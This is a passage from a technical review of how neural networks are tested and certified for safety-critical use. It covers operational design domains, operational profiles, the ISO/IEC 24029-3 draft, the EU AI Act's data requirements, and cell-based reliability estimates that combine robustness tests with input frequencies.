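They maintain that the reduction discards nothing relevant to safety. That is convincing for the altitude limit, because the other aircraft flies level in all their scenarios, but less so for the other reductions. VerticalCAS bases each advisory partly on the previous one, so a test that covers only one previous advisory may not show what happens after the other eight. A faulty network could also tell a pilot who is safely moving away to turn back towards the other aircraft's altitude.

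The team then found that 1.97 million rows of data from its earlier work covered 3.4% of the 192,000 combinations and 2.6% of the 76,416. Nobody had designed the earlier scenarios for coverage, but the result shows that a very large data set can leave most of an ODD untested.

Even full coverage would not give a failure probability, because it requires only one data point per combination and counts all combinations equally. Suppose the system passed one random test in each of the 76,416 combinations. The 95% upper bound on its failure probability would be about 0.004%, but only if every combination were equally frequent in use. If half of all real encounters fell into 500 combinations, only 500 tests would apply to that half, and the bound for that half would be 0.6% even if those 500 combinations were equally frequent.

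Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can direct effort towards improbable conditions. They would let applicants drop very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees, but applicants would then need some estimate of how often those combinations occur. They also call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, since a test in a region does not show that the system works correctly throughout it.

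### Deriving an ODD from data

Experts may not be able to spell out an ODD beforehand, particularly where its parameters interact in complicated ways. Christensen and colleagues, who work at the same German Aerospace Center institute as Stefani, derive it from recorded data. They treat each record as a point in the space of parameters and place a bell-shaped function around it, with a value of 1 at the point itself and values close to 0 far away. If αᵢ(x) is the value of the i-th function at condition x, the combined score is

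α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x)), multiplied over all the points.

Two nearby points that each contribute 0.6 give a score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. If some records come from conditions definitely outside the ODD, the method narrows the functions that contribute most to those conditions' scores until the scores are low enough.

The team tested this on the vertical and horizontal parts of a collision-avoidance system, whose ODDs were already known. It chose thresholds that should exclude about 10% of valid records. More than 99% of the validation points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But the method accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recorded data did not cover large parts of either.

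How often a condition occurs does not affect the functions around the points, because the method first merges repeated records. A condition that occurs 10,000 times counts the same as one that occurs once. The team keeps the counts as documentation, and an assessor could use them as a starting point for an operational profile if the records came from real operation.

The threshold, however, depends on frequencies. The team sets it using separate records in their original proportions, so the 10% exclusion rate is a claim about an input distribution. Suppose someone derived an ODD for the pedestrian detector from the fleet with 10% night driving. In the extreme case, the threshold could reject every night-time record and no daytime record, which would exclude exactly 10% of records in that fleet but 40% in the other. Christensen and colleagues did not evaluate the method under distribution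 shift. They warn that the derived ODD includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and omits safe conditions that nobody recorded.

### What a network sees

Both methods work with parameters that people have chosen, such as altitude and speed. Ryan and McDermid object that a network receives arrays of numbers, and that the features that make an input hard for it may not appear on any human list. Fog, for example, is hard for a human driver but may not be equally hard for a network. They cite street art on a building that an image-recognition network labelled as a bus, and the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They think a more detailed ODD will at best close a few gaps and may create false confidence. They propose instead to probe the trained network to find out where it works,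 then revise the ODD and add safeguards. They report no experiments on this proposal and say they are unsure how feasible it is.

Their objection also applies to frequencies. Suppose the invented detector's 2% miss rate at night is an average of 1% for people walking and 11% for people pushing a bicycle, who make up a tenth of the total. If the share pushing a bicycle rises to three tenths, the night-time rate doubles to 4%. The first fleet's overall miss rate then rises from 0.29% to 0.49%, although the ODD and the share of night driving are unchanged.

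Kaakai and colleagues had offered a partial answer a year earlier by defining the ODD in terms of the data a network may receive. Nominal data lie in the interior of the ODD, edge cases have one parameter at its limit, corner cases lie where limits meet, and outliers fall outside. Two further categories cover data that only look normal. An "inlier" is a point that an error has moved into the ODD, such as an altitude of 20,000 feet wrongly scaled to 2,000. "Novelty" data fall within all the listed ranges but differ in a parameter the ODD omits. In the take-off example, the ODD lists altitude and Mach number but not air temperature. Unusually warm air lowers the Mach number, and the network may then respond wrongly to values that look ordinary.

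The novelty category gives engineers a reason to look for parameters missing from the ODD, but it does not identify them. Kaakai and colleagues accept that a monitor may be unable to detect novelty data in operation. If engineers knew which parameters to measure, they would already have included them in the ODD.

Random sampling from real use avoids part of this difficulty. If testers draw pedestrians at random from one fleet's recordings, people pushing bicycles will appear about as often as they do in those recordings, even if nobody thought to list them. If testers instead assemble a test set from the parameters in the ODD, how often such people appear depends on which pictures the testers happen to find.

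## What do standards and laws require to be stated about test data?

EASA asks for data that follow "the right distribution" but doesn't specify which distribution is right. Other AI standards and laws similarly require representative test data, but they seldom require a developer to state how often each kind of input should occur or to show that the test data match those frequencies.

The international text closest to this subject is Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report, gives an overview of existing methods (ISO/IEC, 2021). Part 2 covers formal methods, which try to prove that a network behaves properly for every input in a region (ISO/IEC, 2023). Part 3 covers statistical methods, which test a sample of inputs. The draft of Part 3 is dated 8 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and BSI, the British standards body, published the identical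 text in February 2026 as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (BSI, 2026). Voting had closed by June 2026, but ISO/IEC's catalogue still lists the 16-page document as under development, so the wording may change.

In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Some of the draft's most useful remarks about distributions are only recommendations or examples.

### What the draft makes mandatory

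The developer must document the intended domain of use, its relevant attributes, and whether the assessment concerns robustness inside or outside that domain. The draft defines a domain as a region of the possible inputs, which makes it much like an operational design domain (ODD).

The clause "Design and development" requires developers to describe the data by its "appropriate characteristics". It suggests nominal ranges, categories, data format, missing values, noise and "expected distribution". The expected distribution is the closest the draft comes to an operational profile, but it is one suggestion among several, and a developer who describes only the ranges and categories seems to comply. "Inception" recommends a formal description of the disturbances that the network should withstand, including their type, variability and intensity, but does not mention their frequency.

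The developer sets thresholds before the assessment, normally at the start of the project, or else during design after measuring baseline performance. This prevents the developer from choosing thresholds that the test results already meet, provided the baseline came from data other than the test data.

The main requirement on test data, in "Verification and validation", is that the tests cover the domain "as much as possible", with data sets that are "complete and representative of the domain they represent". As with EASA's objectives, one data set can rarely both cover the domain and represent it well. The developer may divide the data into regions but must justify the division. In the draft's example, a tester adds Gaussian noise to one copy of a set of images and uniform noise to another. The comparison is fair because the underlying images are the same.

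The network's robustness "in each part of the domain" must then meet the threshold for that part. If the failure probability qᵢ is below a limit t in every part, then the overall failure probability Q = Σ pᵢ × qᵢ is below t for any mix of the parts. The invented pedestrian detector meets an overall limit of 0.5% in the first fleet, but if the same limit applies to night driving separately, it fails in both fleets because its miss rate at night is 2%.

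Developers can weaken this protection by setting a looser threshold for the difficult part of the domain. With a night limit of 3%, the detector passes, but 3% is then the only limit that holds for every mix of day and night. Developers can also divide the domain by road type and never separate day from night. The draft allows both choices if developers justify them.

Testers must also try meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as rain and darkness. The draft recommends, but does not require, that test data be semantically independent of the training data. For example, two video frames of the same street corner taken a second apart would not be semantically independent.

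After release, the developer has to collect data representative of actual use and check the network against the same thresholds, at regular intervals set by the risk assessment. If the network keeps learning, the developer has to test each update on both the new data distribution and the previous one. These checks can reveal that the original test data had the wrong mix of inputs, but only once people are relying on the system.

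### Three types of data set

The clause "Datasets needed for robustness assessment" describes three types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type | Contents | Example for a speech recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Common | One collection of inputs, often with automatic changes applied during the test | 1,000 ordinary recordings, to which the tester adds static |
| Instance-level contrastive | Pairs of inputs that differ only in the condition under test | The same people reading the same sentences in a quiet room and in a café |
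| Set-level contrastive | Two separate collections, one for normal and one for abnormal conditions | Office recordings from one supplier and street recordings from another |

In both contrastive types, the normal data must represent the intended domain of use. For a common data set, the draft only recommends similarity to the data expected in production. The abnormal data must show the condition under test, but the developer does not have to state how often that condition occurs.

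This matters when the assessment rests on a drop in performance. Suppose the speech recogniser is 96% accurate on office recordings and 86% accurate on street recordings. The draft compares the drop of 10 percentage points with the threshold. The verdict is therefore the same whether a tenth of users' recordings come from the street, which makes overall accuracy 95%, or four tenths do, which makes it 92%.

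In set-level data, the two collections may also come from different sources, and the condition under test need only be the "main" difference between them. If the street recordings also contain more elderly speakers, some of the drop may be due to age. Pairs avoid this problem because both recordings come from the same person, but computer-added static may not resemble real street noise.

Developers may select existing data, generate new data, search a repository for pairs or transform the data they have. In each case, they must document and justify the process, including the selection criteria and any automated tools. An assessor can learn a lot from this record, because the data alone may not show how the developers chose them.

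### A speech recogniser with mostly male users

The draft gives an example of a mismatch in frequencies. A developer builds a German speech recogniser for equal numbers of men and women, but in one setting 80% of the speakers are men. The draft notes that performance may then differ from the expected level and calls this a robustness concern.

It gives no error rates, but if the system failed on 4% of men's requests and 8% of women's, the change from equal numbers to 80% men would lower Q from 6% to 4.8%. If the two rates were reversed, the same change would raise Q to 7.2%.

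The draft lists this example under out-of-domain robustness, which it extends to conditions "where the data is distributed differently". Its other example under that heading is a system for the German spoken in Germany that receives Austrian German, which contains words and pronunciations from outside the intended domain. The men in the first example, however, are all speakers for whom the developer built the system, so they are inside the domain if it is a region of possible inputs, as the draft defines it.

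The clause "In-domain robustness assessment" adds to the confusion by discussing distribution shift. A developer with too many male users could therefore classify the problem as in-domain or not. The classification matters because the developer must document which kind of robustness it assessed, and a reader told that a network is "robust in its domain" cannot tell whether the claim still holds when the mix of users changes. The draft allows, but does not require, developers to remove this ambiguity by including the expected frequencies in the documented domain.

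The same clause defines distribution shift by comparison with the training data, but the validity of a confidence bound depends on how the test data compare with deployment. If a developer trains a network on American roads and tests it on a random sample of British driving, the bound is valid for Britain even if driving in the two countries is very different. A test set that closely resembles the training data may give an invalid bound if it doesn't represent deployment.

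### Passing without a confidence level

The draft does not specify a test of representativeness, a minimum number of tests or a confidence level, and it does not mention operational profiles. One clause, on whether a system can reach a given set of states, recommends "a sufficient number of sequences" but gives no figure. Confidence intervals appear only in an example in which the tester retrains the network on resampled data sets. These intervals describe how much performance varies between the trained networks, not how uncertain the failure probability of the released network is.

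This omission is serious because, under "Targeted assessment of the system's response to a perturbation", a system "shall be considered robust" if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. If the threshold is 1% and the tester runs 100 random tests, the system passes only if it has no failures. A system with a true failure probability of 2% would pass with probability 0.98^100, or 13%. With ten tests, it would pass 82% of the time. The zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the failure probability after 100 successes, and the tester would need 299 successes to bring that bound below 1%, but the draft's rule would pass the system after ten.

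The clause "Assessment through statistical reliability engineering" comes closer to a confidence bound. The tester estimates the probability that the network violates a property and compares it with a critical probability fixed beforehand. The clause cites a method that treats this comparison as a statistical hypothesis test. But the clause concerns only local robustness and sets no confidence level either.

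A standard for every kind of neural network could require developers to choose a confidence level and report it, even though it cannot reasonably set one number of tests for all of them, since a film recommender needs less certainty than a pedestrian detector. IEC 61508 also covers many industries, and it states explicit assumptions for its calculation, including one about the input distribution. The draft refers readers to ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality, for detailed guidance on statistical assessment, but it does so in a note, and notes in ISO standards are not binding.

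### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and its most detailed requirements are for "high-risk" systems. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The original dates, in August 2026 and August 2027, were postponed partly because of delays in preparing technical standards, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

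The European Commission's *Article 9* (consolidated text of July 2026) requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its intended purpose. Like the ISO draft, it requires the threshold to be set in advance, but it does not specify whether the measured failure rate or an upper confidence bound must be below that threshold.

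The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and must take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. These requirements come closer to an operational profile than anything the ISO draft makes mandatory before release. For example, a provider who expects 80% of speakers to be male would find it hard to argue that the share of men in the test data is irrelevant.

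Article 10 also requires providers to address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", and to identify gaps in the data. A test profile fits naturally among these assumptions. An assumption such as "these recordings represent callers to German banks, 60% of them over 50" is specific enough for an assessor to check, but the Act does not require that much precision.

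Article 10 allows data sets to meet the quality criteria individually or in combination. This suits training better than testing, because a confidence bound requires the test data alone to match deployment. Suppose half of a medical system's future patients are under 50, and the provider trains it on younger patients and tests it on older ones. If the two sets are equally large, their combination has the right age mix, but the tests don't measure performance on younger patients. A regulator could object under Article 9, which requires testing to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose.

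artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* contains the requirement for an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness. Providers must declare the accuracy and its metrics in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to add the mix of inputs behind the figure. The two testers of the cat and dog classifier could declare 94% and 86% for the same product. Other parts of the Act require providers to describe the main characteristics of the test data in their technical documentation and, where appropriate, to give users relevant information about the data. A careful buyer should ask for both.

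### European standards in preparation

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards on subjects that include data sets, accuracy and robustness.

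The draft most relevant to test distributions is prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of data sets. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, its scope includes test data and covers "metrics and methodology" for assessing representativeness. These would fill a gap in ISO/IEC 24029-3. The scope does not specify whether the metrics will compare frequencies in the data with frequencies in use. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025), convenor of the responsible working group, presented an outline that included the semantic independence of test data, which the ISO draft only recommends.

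Work on robustness is at an earlier stage. A guide from the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, lists prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness", as an important reference in preparation. But StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists Part 2 of that series as a standard on transparency. Accuracy and robustness are now separate projects, Parts 4 and 5, which both began on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The high-risk rules first apply 16 months after that date.

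Other parts of the programme are further along. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for public comment in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert lists the quality management standard, EN 18286, as in force since 14 October.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that certain AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry was favourable. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. If a statistician objects during the enquiry that a definition of "representative" ignores frequencies, the first edition may therefore appear with the definition unchanged. The process has also been criticised for its lack of openness, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for improvements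 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Road vehicles and medical devices

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a specification for safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It supplements the car industry's existing standards for functional safety and for hazards that arise without any fault. It gives data sets a life cycle like that of other safety-related work products, with requirements, design, verification and maintenance, and it covers properties such as representativeness and completeness. The developer has to defend the evidence in a safety argument. This evidence can include an operational profile, but how precise the profile is depends on the developer and on how closely the assessor questions it.

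The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more explicit about statistics. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers of medical devices that use AI describe in their submissions where the test data came from and how well the data represent the intended patients. It also recommends confidence intervals and separate results for relevant subgroups. The intervals account for sampling error, and the description of the patients helps a reviewer judge whether the sample came from the right population. FDA guidance is not binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it because the agency reviews their devices.

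Medical testers often have good reason to include extra diseased patients in a test set, because a random sample may contain few cases of a rare disease. The FDA's older guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology accepts such test sets. Suppose a device misses 20% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients. Its overall error rate is 12.5% on a test set in which half the patients have cancer, but about 5.1% in a screening programme where one patient in 200 does. A manufacturer who reports only the overall error rate from the test set therefore gives a hospital the wrong figure for its own patients. If the manufacturer reports the two rates separately, the hospital can calculate the right one, provided that the cancers in the test set resemble those it will see.

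## How are robustness results combined with an operational profile for a neural network?

A hospital that knows a device's error rates for sick and healthy patients can weight them by its own mix of patients to get an overall error rate. Several research teams have applied the same calculation to neural networks, using much smaller groups of almost identical inputs, such as one picture and its slightly noisy copies. A local robustness test measures how often the network fails within each group, and the operational profile gives the group's frequency, which is used as its weight.

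### The local measure

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, measure local robustness as the probability that a randomly altered input makes the network violate some property. They express the property as a function s(x) that is zero or above when the network violates it. For a classifier, s(x) can be the highest score of any other label minus the score of the original one. The violation probability is then

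P(s(X) ≥ 0), where X is drawn from the perturbation distribution.

If the property is that the output stays the same, this equals 1 − R(x), the share of alterations that change the output.

Violations can be so rare that plain random sampling never finds one, so Webb and colleagues adapt multi-level splitting. The method starts with 10,000 randomly perturbed copies of the input and keeps the tenth that come closest to a violation. It duplicates these until there are 10,000 again, moves each one at random without letting it retreat, and repeats the selection. If it takes six such rounds to reach violations, the estimated probability is 0.1 to the power six, or one in a million.

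They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal proofs had already shown that 172 of the network's 500 specified properties could be violated. Plain random sampling, with ten billion samples per property, found no violation for eight of the 172, while splitting found violations for all of them. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with random sampling.

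The result depends heavily on the perturbation distribution. In another experiment, Webb and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network was already mostly robust to random changes of up to 0.1 before this training began. The training made it more robust to changes of up to 0.2, but it started to become less robust to changes of up to 0.3 after about 20 passes through the training data.

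The failure rate also depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose a network misclassifies a picture only if its brightness rises by more than 0.08, and brightness can change by at most 0.1 in either direction. If all changes in that range are equally likely, the network fails on 10% of copies. If the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.04, cut off at the same limits, it fails on 1.7%. If a faulty camera always adds 0.09, the network fails on every copy.

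*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* takes the lowest robustness over a set of perturbation distributions. The result is never higher than the robustness under any one distribution in the set, and never lower than worst-case adversarial robustness. If the set contains every possible distribution, including those that always apply the same change, the result equals the adversarial measure. The assessor therefore still has to decide which distributions are plausible. In practice, the method searches among mixtures of Gaussians, and if it misses the worst distribution, the reported robustness is too high. On three image benchmarks, its robustness estimates were lower than those under the noise distributions researchers usually assume.

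### The cell-based reliability model

Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2021), in *Statistically robust neural network classification*, extended the local measure to a whole network by averaging over its inputs as well as the perturbations. A reliability claim also requires an operational profile and correct labels. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, supplied both in a model that Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, then developed further. It has five steps:

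1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label.
2. Find the correct label of each cell.
3. Estimate qᵢ, the share of cell i that the network misclassifies.
4. Estimate pᵢ, the frequency of cell i in use.
5. Add up the products pᵢ × qᵢ.

This is the earlier sum Q = Σ pᵢ × qᵢ, with cells in place of demand classes. For a classifier, Q is the probability of misclassification per input.

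Dong and colleagues illustrate the steps with a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network must sort points in a square into two classes. The points might stand for red and green traffic lights. The square has sides of length 1, and the closest two recorded points with different labels are 0.004013 apart. Dong and colleagues therefore divide the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004, so that no cell can contain two recorded points with different labels.

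This step relies on r-separation, the observation that in real image collections, pictures with different correct labels are at least some minimum distance apart. That distance is typically three to seven times the largest change that robustness researchers test. But an estimate based on the closest recorded pair with different labels is optimistic, because new data can only lower the minimum. Dong and colleagues suggest checking the estimate as data arrive and redrawing the cells if it changes much.

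In the second step, a cell that contains labelled data takes their label. If new data in the cell have conflicting labels, the model counts the whole cell as misclassified. If the cell contains no data, the network itself classifies random points in it, and the most common answer becomes the "correct" label.

This last rule is the weakest part of the model, because it cannot reveal a cell in which the network is consistently wrong. With two classes, a cell where the network misclassifies 90% of inputs will get the wrong label and a qᵢ of 10%. Dong and colleagues therefore have to assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. They suggest paying people to label regions where this assumption may be false, but an assessor would first have to find those regions.

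To estimate qᵢ, they assume that all points in the cell are equally likely, draw points from it at random, and count the wrong labels. They compare each output with the cell's correct label, so a wrong label counts as a failure even if the network gives it consistently. Consistent errors do not count as failures in R(x).

They estimate pᵢ, the frequency of cell i, with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped curve on every recorded point and averages the curves. The height of the averaged curve at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the cell's frequency. The records need no labels, so they are easier to collect than test data, but they have to come from actual use or something close to it. Training data often don't meet this requirement, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples from every class.

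### How the uncertainties combine

Both pᵢ and qᵢ are estimates. If their errors are independent, the variance of the sum is

Var(Q) = Σ [qᵢ² Var(pᵢ) + pᵢ² Var(qᵢ) + Var(pᵢ) Var(qᵢ)].

The confidence bound is the estimate plus z times the square root of this variance, where z is 1.96 for 97.5% confidence. This assumes the error of the sum is normally distributed.

Suppose a sign classifier has only three cells. The assessor estimated the cell frequencies from 1,000 logged pictures and each qᵢ from 10,000 altered copies. The table gives standard errors after the ± signs.

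| Cell | Frequency pᵢ | Share misclassified qᵢ | pᵢ × qᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | 0.70 ± 0.0145 | 0.001 ± 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| Dirty sign | 0.25 ± 0.0137 | 0.010 ± 0.0010 | 0.0025 |
| Snow-covered sign | 0.05 ± 0.0069 | 0.200 ± 0.0040 | 0.0100 |

The estimate of Q is 0.0132, or 1.32%. The total variance is 2.07 × 10⁻⁶, and its square root is 0.00144, so the 97.5% upper bound is 0.0132 + 1.96 × 0.00144, or 1.60%.

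More than nine-tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often signs are covered in snow. Testing a hundred times as many altered copies lowers the bound only to 1.59%, while logging ten times as many pictures lowers it to 1.43%. An assessor who works only on the robustness tests could therefore use a lot of computing time and barely lower the bound.

Dong and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is hard to justify. The frequencies must add up to 1, so if one is too high, others must be too low. In the three-cell example, ignoring this only makes the bound slightly too cautious. Density estimation causes a more serious problem. In the Siemens example, each bell curve has a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so a single data point raises the estimated frequency of thousands of cells. The formula treats the errors in these estimates as independent, so they largely cancel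 out in the sum, and the bound can be much too narrow.

### Results on the synthetic data

Dong and colleagues applied the model to the Siemens data and to two other sets of points in a square, one sparse and one dense.

| Data | Error on test set | Estimated Q | 97.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse set | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense set | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

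On the Siemens data, weighting the cells by the operational profile instead of equally raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%. This is because inputs are most frequent near the border between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes.

In all three cases, however, the error on the test set is above the upper bound, and for the sparse set it is almost ten times the bound. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the networks are robust, but this does not fully explain it. If the test points follow the operational profile, as the model assumes of its data, their error rate is an unbiased estimate of Q. The labelling rule may account for much of the gap, since it hides consistent mistakes in empty cells. The wide bell curves may also understate how many inputs fall near the border.

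The bounds also equal the estimate plus 1.96 times the published variance, but the formula requires the square root of the variance. Either the published variances are mislabelled standard deviations or the bounds are too low. Using the square root would raise the Siemens bound to 0.88%, still less than half the test error.

### What breaks with real images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values. A handwritten digit in the MNIST benchmark has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel had only two ranges, dark and light, there would be about 10^236 cells. Almost all of them would contain no data, so there would be very little basis for estimating density, and the network would have to label nearly every cell itself.

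Zhao and colleagues' first workaround was to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture to a few numbers and can rebuild an approximate picture from them. They used 8 numbers per picture for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, and estimated the frequencies in this smaller space. They still had to test robustness on full pictures.

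They also tested only the most frequent cells. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing cells in order of frequency until they cover, say, 99% of use, then counting every other cell as misclassified as a precaution. The sum stays valid, but the untested 1% adds one percentage point to the bound. Supporting a claim of one failure in a thousand would require tests that cover more than 99.9% of use.

Dong and colleagues replaced this with random sampling. They rebuild a picture from each compressed data point, surround it with a small region of altered copies, and test k of these regions. With wᵢ as the estimated density at picture i, the estimate is

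Q ≈ Σ wᵢ qᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the k sampled regions.

If the data already follow the operational profile, this formula counts frequency twice, because a common kind of picture appears often in the sample and also gets a high weight. Suppose two equally large parts of the compressed space hold 90% and 10% of the data, and the network fails on 1% of inputs in the first and 10% in the second. The true Q is 1.9%. The formula weights each input in the first part nine times as heavily as one in the second, which raises the first part's share of the total from 90% to 98.8% and lowers the estimate to 1.1%. A plain average over the sampled regions would be correct in this case. The density weights would suit a sample spread evenly over the space.

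The tested regions also cover only a tiny part of the possible pictures. A new photograph falls into the region around an old one only if every pixel matches to within the permitted change, which will rarely happen outside a fixed camera's view of a still scene. The tests therefore show how the network handles noise on familiar pictures, and the assessor has to assume that new pictures are no harder.

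### Results on images and vehicles

Dong and colleagues compared normal training with adversarial training, in which developers deliberately alter the training pictures to mislead the network.

| Network | Error on test set | Estimated Q |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

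For CIFAR-10, test error and the estimated Q favour different networks. Adversarial training nearly doubles the error on ordinary test images but cuts the estimated Q by more than two thirds, because the network is much more robust to noise. Which network is better in practice depends on whether real images contain noise like that in the tests.

Estimates of Q are also sensitive to the method. In their earlier version, Zhao and colleagues estimated 3.65% for an MNIST network with the same test error of 2.35%, which is 77 times the later estimate of 0.047%. The two versions choose, size and weight regions differently. These estimates may be useful for comparing networks under one fixed method, but they differ too much for either to support a claim such as "fewer than one error in a thousand".

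Two case studies used the object detector YOLOv3 on robots. The first was a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a water tank and recognises six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. The second was a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced the estimated Q for the underwater vehicle, but Dong and colleagues warn that it may do harm for the ground vehicle, because the detector's average precision on test pictures fell from 99% to 80%.

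Retraining cut precision for one-way signs from 99% to 52%, while precision for cross signs hardly changed. How much the retraining harms a particular vehicle therefore depends on which signs are on its route. To simplify the calculation, the team also removed pictures with more than one kind of object. This changes the input distribution, and the estimates don't cover such scenes.

A third study compared the model's estimate with direct sampling, using a decision tree with 11 inputs that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients. The estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 plain random samples. This agreement supports the calculation for a small problem, but it doesn't support the assumed distribution of patients.

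Some misclassifications are more dangerous than others. Mistaking a red light for green may cause a crash, while mistaking green for red only causes a delay. The reliability model can count only the dangerous errors. Dong and colleagues use fault trees, diagrams of how component failures lead to accidents, to work out how reliable the classifier has to be. In his 2025 survey, Zhao adds that the perturbations should match conditions in use and that their permitted size should come from the system's specification. He considers doing all this rigorously an open problem.

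### Later work

Most research since then has improved the local measure without addressing the operational profile. Zhao's survey lists 15 approaches to evaluating probabilistic robustness, and only the cell-based model uses an operational profile. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 trained networks on seven public data sets. In most cases, adversarial training improved robustness to random noise more than methods designed for that purpose did, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered images. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results above.

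Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a quick measure that needs no access to a network's internals. It gives an upper limit, which holds with high probability, on the network's mean squared error when random noise alters the inputs. The limit applies to a given data set, which takes the place of the operational profile. Zhao (2026) notes that a public data set is only a proxy for actual use until someone establishes how the two are related.

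*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the weighted sum to teams of language-model agents. It uses an operational profile with a range of possible frequencies for each demand class, because a single value cannot be determined from a short usage log.

### Estimating accuracy with fewer labels

An assessor with many recorded inputs from actual use can avoid cells by labelling a random sample and counting the errors. But labels are often expensive, so researchers have looked for samples that provide more information per label. Dong and colleagues describe two such methods. Zenan Li and colleagues (2019) divide the inputs into groups using information from the network and sample from each group. Antonio Guerriero and colleagues (2021) select inputs using signs that the network may be wrong, then correct for the selection so that the accuracy estimate stays unbiased.

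A simple version of this idea uses the network's confidence. Suppose the network is confident about 90% of the recorded pictures, with a 1% error rate, and unsure about the other 10%, with a 30% error rate. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. A plain random sample of 500 labelled pictures estimates this rate with a standard error of 0.87 percentage points. If the assessor instead labels 331 confident cases and 169 unsure ones, and weights the two error rates by 0.9 and 0.1, the standard error falls to 0.61 points. A plain random sample would need about 1,020 labels to do as well.

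The second sample also contains about 54 errors instead of 20, which gives developers more to learn from. The weights correct for the extra hard cases, much as importance weighting corrects for a difference between test and deployment distributions. If the network's confidence predicts its mistakes poorly, the assessor loses the savings, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as every recorded input has a known chance of selection.

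### Adversarial examples that are likely in use

Developers also search for failures to fix. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that the network misclassifies, and search programs can produce huge numbers of them. Many will never occur in practice, and retraining on those is like removing the very rare software faults in Adams's study.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, propose looking for "operational" adversarial examples, which lie where the operational profile is dense. This is a stricter condition than realism. A photograph of a stop sign half buried by a sandstorm is realistic, but a delivery robot in Liverpool will hardly ever encounter that scene, whereas raindrops on its lens will be common.

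In their plan, developers first estimate the profile and build a data set that follows it. They then choose starting pictures that are both common and likely to lead to errors, and search around each one for natural-looking alterations that the network misclassifies. Finally, they retrain the network on these alterations, estimate its reliability again, and repeat the process until the reliability is good enough. The paper is a research plan and reports no experiments. It also leaves out deliberate attacks, because an attacker's choices are hard to describe with a probability distribution. Webb and colleagues make a similar point about their own measure, noting that an attacker can look for the one alteration that random noise would almost never produce.

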